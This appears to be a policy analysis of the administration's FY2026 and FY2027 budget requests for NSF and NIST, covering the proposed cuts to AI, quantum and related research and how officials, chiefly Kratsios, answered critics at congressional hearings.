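The administration's research priorities memorandum told agencies to give priority to the physical, biological and engineering sciences, and to support the mathematics, physics and materials research related to quantum technology. NSF cited the memorandum at the start of its FY2027 request, but proposed cutting biology by 72%, engineering by 75%, and mathematics and the physical sciences by 67% from their FY2025 levels.

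### The FY2027 request

In April 2026 the administration promised, as it had the year before, to keep the country on the "cutting edge" of AI and quantum technology, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. NSF named both fields "Frontier Initiatives", its term for research of the highest strategic importance to the nation, and cited the AI Action Plan in support of its AI work. But it proposed cutting its AI funding by about a third.

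| NSF funding, millions of dollars | FY2024 | FY2025 plan | FY2026 and FY2027 requests (same amount) | Change from FY2024 | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 635.65 | 965.18 | 655.23 | +3.1% | −32.1% |
| Quantum | 230.15 | 365.46 | 231.15 | +0.4% | −36.8% |
| Networking and information technology | 1,765.81 | 1,961.80 | 821.34 | −53.5% | −58.1% |
| CISE, total | 989.35 | 932.72 | 346.27 | −65.0% | −62.9% |

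The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. Zhang (2026) also reported the AI and quantum cuts in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*. That article used FY2025 as the baseline because NSF had not yet divided its FY2026 money by subject.

The two requests contain identical amounts for all four rows and for the biology, engineering, and mathematics and physical sciences directorates. The administration appears to have reused its earlier figures, even though Congress had rejected them and NSF's AI funding had since grown, at least on paper. The later request therefore "maintained" AI funding relative to the earlier one, but not relative to what NSF had planned to spend in FY2025. NSF itself listed the request beside the FY2025 figure and showed a reduction of $309.95 million.

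The request included $246.5 million for graduate research fellowships, up from $127.3 million in the FY2026 request but still 43% below FY2025. NSF expected to support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200, and to award 2,100 research grants instead of 5,800. The success rate for research grants would fall from 18% to 7%, though the average grant would be 14% larger.

NIST's AI programs fared better. The administration asked for $73 million for them, up from $56 million in FY2026, and for 34 more staff, according to the House Science Committee. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI. This time NIST gave a specific amount for AI, which it proposed to raise while cutting other programs. Its FY2026 submission had described the same approach without figures. The $17 million increase equals about 5% of NSF's proposed AI cut. Quantum research at NIST, which OMB had also promised a year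 earlier to maintain, would fall from $90 million to $62 million.

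## How officials answered their critics

Keeping AI funding level helps the AI Action Plan only if AI research can do well while related fields shrink. Former NSF leaders, scientific societies and Democrats in Congress doubted that it could. Kratsios gave most of the administration's answers, usually at congressional hearings.

### The critics' argument

On 3 May 2025, the day after Vought sent his letter to Collins, 13 former leaders of NSF urged Congress to reject a "draconian budget plan". They warned that it would "decimate the research workforce, and take a decade or more to recover", as Hiar reported in *13 former NSF leaders to Congress* (2025). The signatories included France Córdova, who directed NSF during Trump's first term, and Dan Reed, whom Trump had appointed to the board that oversees the agency. Sudip Parikh, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science,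 told Zimmer, Broad and colleagues (2025) of the *New York Times* that the United States "will no longer be in the global race" if Congress agreed to the cuts.

These warnings covered American science as a whole, but they also apply to AI. Modern AI grew out of many fields, including psychology, neuroscience, statistics and physics. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that used tools from physics, and Hinton had studied experimental psychology. Nobody running a research budget in the 1970s could have known which grants would matter to AI decades later. AI still needs people trained in these fields, and federal grants pay for much of that training. Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, said in January 2026, "We can't lead in AI by building faster and training slower." A budget that protects AI funding and cuts the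 rest would leave the AI Action Plan with fewer people and ideas to draw on, though the damage might take years to appear.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Vought on 5 November 2025 that China's total research spending had reached $500 billion in 2024, up 48% since 2020. He added that at least 85 US-based scientists had joined Chinese institutions full time since 2024. That number is small compared with the 60,400 senior researchers NSF supported in FY2024, but more than half of the moves took place in 2025.

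The critics showed that AI has drawn on many fields, but not how much research in those fields it needs now, when companies employ many of the leading researchers. Officials could have argued that AI no longer depends much on neighboring fields, or that someone else would pay for the work NSF dropped. They could also have accepted some harm to AI in exchange for a smaller budget.

### Deferring to other officials

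Senators asked about possible cuts before the budget request existed. At Kratsios's confirmation hearing on 25 February 2025, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked how he reconciled his support for federal science with a possible cut to NSF. She said she did not want to find out later that he had told the administration to "take a meat cleaver to NSF". Kratsios endorsed public funding of basic research. Asked about reports of a cut of up to 66%, he said he would defer to the president and OMB on the totals (Zhang, 2025, *OSTP Director Nominee Talks Federal Layoffs and R&D Strategy*).

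This was a reasonable answer for a nominee, since OMB sets the figures. But it did not address the criticism and left Vought to explain the totals.

Vought defended the NSF cuts before Congress in 2026, according to a headline on PBS's *OMB Director Vought testifies before Senate panel on Trump's 2027 budget request*. At a House hearing on 30 June, Democrats pressed him on OMB's proposed rule to give political appointees the final say over grants. He defended the rule and said OMB also wanted to reduce indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration (Zhang, 2026). COSSA's *House Appropriations Committee holds OMB Oversight Hearing* reports that when asked whether he had told agencies such as NSF to follow the rule before it took effect, he said they were obeying an executive order from the previous August.

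These answers mostly changed the subject to who controls research money. Lower indirect costs could be part of a real answer, because the government would pay less for the same research. NSF announced a 15% limit on these costs in May 2025, and 16 states sued over it. If a university had been charging 50 cents in indirect costs for every dollar of research, the limit would reduce a $150 grant to $115, a saving of 23%. Even if the university could cover the difference, that saving is well short of a 57% cut.

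In his November letter, Krishnamoorthi had also asked Vought whether OMB had assessed how the cuts would affect American competitiveness with China, and whether it had analyzed their effects on university research and the training of scientists. Such an analysis would have been the administration's best evidence against its critics. Vought is not known to have replied publicly.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, was due to testify on his budget before Senate and House appropriators on 4 and 5 June 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025). He is also not known to have explained how a smaller NIST could do more work on AI. In January 2026, Kratsios told House members that he would raise their questions about NIST's manufacturing programs with Lutnick. In July, he referred questions about NSF's funding to NSF, which had been without a director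 since April 2025.

### Pointing to AI's own budget

Officials most often answered that the administration's priorities were safe. On 2 May 2025, OSTP spokeswoman Victoria LaCivita told Zimmer and colleagues that the budget would shift money toward fields where the country had to stay ahead, while "ending woke science spending". She called AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy "amongst the most important technologies of our lifetime".

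LaCivita defended the administration against the charge that it did not value AI, which few critics had made. The critics disputed LaCivita's assumption that the government can protect AI by funding AI. LaCivita also implied that the research losing money was "woke", although much of the cut would have fallen on engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

A Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan on 10 September 2025. In his written *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Kratsios (2025) praised the work of companies and universities and asked Congress for clearer regulation and faster permits. He did not mention the proposed cuts.

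At a House subcommittee hearing on 14 January 2026, Kratsios said that "even in our attempt to try to right size the budget", AI was "the one area where we have kept a consistent amount of proposed budget funding". Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) placed this remark after criticism from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, which made it read like a reply to him. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) shows that Kratsios was answering Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full committee, who had asked which parts of the AI Action Plan did most for the economy. Whitesides spoke later, called what had happened to American science "reprehensible", and told Kratsios that he did not need to respond.

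Kratsios's claim was roughly correct for the FY2026 request if the baseline is FY2024, though the administration had also kept quantum research funding level. The claim became harder to defend in April, when the administration proposed about a third less for AI at NSF than the agency had planned for FY2025. Even if the claim were fully accurate, it would answer only part of the criticism, because it would show that AI grants were safe but not that AI didn't need the other research.

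When Whitesides asked about the risk of AI systems that improve themselves, Kratsios said that federally funded research could "make a big impact" on the problem and that the government should fund people working on it. He did not say how much funding he had in mind, and the FY2026 request would have cut AI funding in NSF's computer science directorate, a natural place to fund that research.

Scott Franklin, a Republican appropriator from Florida, also wanted the plan funded. He told Kratsios that "we got to have the dollars to back it up" and asked which programs Congress should sustain. Kratsios named small nuclear reactors and the Genesis Mission, both centered on the Energy Department. Franklin sits on the subcommittee that funds the department, which may explain why Kratsios did not mention NSF or NIST.

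### Choosing the right research

Kratsios came closer to addressing the critics' argument on 19 May 2025, in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences and a discussion afterward with its president, Marcia McNutt. He said that spending more on the wrong things "is far worse than spending less money on the right things". Nextgov's *Scientific research needs more precise federal funding, White House tech leader says* reported that he then called for "resetting the way that we think about spending" at science agencies. COSSA's *Trump Science Advisor Outlines Science Vision* presents the comparison as his justification for ending thousands of grants.

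AI would have lost little if the cuts had fallen only on "the wrong things". But the critics wanted the government to keep funding good research at about the same level, not to spend more on bad research, and his comparison leaves that option out. He also credited the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, with finding "large amounts of money" spent on things outside the national interest. Such findings might justify ending particular grants, but they do not explain deep cuts to whole fields such as mathematics.

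He made a similar argument at a House hearing on 22 July 2026, saying that Washington must become "opinionated about what the most important priorities are for America". He named AI, quantum computing, fusion and space, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The principle is sound because any government has to choose, but the next important idea in AI may come from a field that is not on his list.

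### Staff and students

The AI Action Plan assigns much of its work on testing and standards to NIST, so staff losses there affect the plan directly. At the January 2026 hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said that the proposed cuts to the agency's budget and laboratory staff would "hinder NIST's AI-related efforts". When she questioned Kratsios, she asked about the Manufacturing Extension Partnership instead. He said he "would love to learn more about this one specifically", although the administration had proposed eight months earlier to close the program.

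Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that NSF had lost over a third of its staff. He asked how the administration could reconcile this with its new U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for temporary government jobs. Kratsios called the staff losses and the Tech Force "separate issues". He said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in the Tech Force, and that agencies needed leaders willing to "right size" them. He added that he was "not familiar with the particular firings at NIST".

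The Tech Force is a partial answer if the government mainly lacks software engineers. It is less clear that people on short postings from technology companies could replace measurement specialists. Minutes later, Kratsios told Subramanyam that NIST had "a very important role" in developing ways to test AI models, which is work for such specialists.

Kratsios gave similar replies about students. When Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked about AI training at community colleges, Kratsios named two NSF programs that prepare people for technical jobs and urged Congress to support them "both through authorization and appropriation", although the FY2026 request would have cut most of NSF's education funding.

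At the July hearing, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that major research universities had accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, with admissions down 17% for international students and 13% for Americans. Kratsios answered that the government wanted to "back young American scientists", according to IANS's *US science shift raises concerns for researchers* (2026), and described faster grants and long-term support. These measures could help the people who receive them, but they do not replace the lost places, and NSF would support far fewer graduate students under the FY2027 request. Lofgren's figures do not prove that federal policy caused the whole decline, but they suggest that the reduction in training that critics feared has already begun.

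### The Genesis Mission and NSF's grants

The administration had a stronger answer by July 2026. The Genesis Mission combines government data and supercomputers with AI to speed up research. Kratsios had told the House in January that its goal was to "double the output of US R&D in a decade". If it works, agencies could get more science from each dollar. In his written testimony for 22 July, *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2026), Kratsios also argued that the mission's grand challenges would "inspire and test new AI methods and architectures". If so, AI would benefit from other sciences as well as help them.

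Kratsios did not use this argument to justify the cuts, and the timing would make that difficult. The FY2026 request would have left NSF with 43% of its previous budget within a year. To maintain its research output, NSF would have had to produce 2.3 times as much per dollar immediately, rather than over a decade. Genesis also depends on other sciences for its data. AI can find new results in old measurements, but new measurements still need funding. Kratsios told the House in January that he hoped to bring in data from NSF and NIST.

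The House Science Committee had called the July hearing to assess the FY2027 budget request. Kratsios did not mention the proposed cuts to NSF or NIST in his written testimony, but he announced that agencies had made "more than $5 billion in total commitments" to Genesis. That total is not comparable to the similar sum, $5.2 billion, that the FY2026 request would have cut from NSF in one year. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026) explains that the commitments from 20 agencies include future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities as well as research awards.

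AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) gives some of the amounts:

- The Energy Department committed more than $250 million to its first awards, for 278 projects involving 142 universities and 157 companies.
- The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from FY2026 and over $1.3 billion from FY2027.
- NASA estimated that it would contribute more than $100 million over several years.

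These add up to about $1.85 billion, most of it defense money for a fiscal year that had not begun. Companies and other partners promised another $800 million, some of which may be computing credits and other in-kind contributions.

Genesis partly answers the criticism because it pays for research in many fields, much of it at universities. But it redirects money within a shrinking total. Kratsios told the committee that funds would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

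Lofgren asked whether any of the $5 billion came from money that Congress had appropriated to NSF, and what had happened to nearly $1 billion that she said the administration was taking back from NSF's directorates. "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF," Kratsios replied. According to an August letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2026), *Nature* reported two days after this exchange that $300 million from mathematics and the physical sciences at NSF would go to an OSTP program called Grand Research Challenges. If so, the administration was paying for its own priorities with money from fields that AI draws on. An agency can properly spend part of its budget on a joint program, so NSF's participation in Genesis does not by itself show a diversion. Kratsios could have settled the question by naming the NSF programs that had contributed.

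Kratsios accepted a critic's complaint most directly when Whitesides asked about NSF's grants. Whitesides cited figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, showing that the number of awards had fallen 55% between FY2024 and FY2026 and their total value 30%. The average award had therefore grown by more than half, which favors established researchers over newcomers. Kratsios said the agency was checking that awards matched the president's priorities, and denied that the White House chose which proposals to fund. But he also said it was "important for us to get these appropriate dollars out to scientists" and promised to help, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. His promise applied to money Congress had already provided, while the administration was still asking for less than half as much for the following year.

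Lofgren and Whitesides noted in their August letter that they could not compel him to testify because they were in the minority. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Lofgren expects to lead the Science Committee in the new Congress. She told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026) that she plans to investigate withheld NSF funds and write laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". She also named AI, quantum research and fusion as legislative priorities, all of which were on Kratsios's July list.
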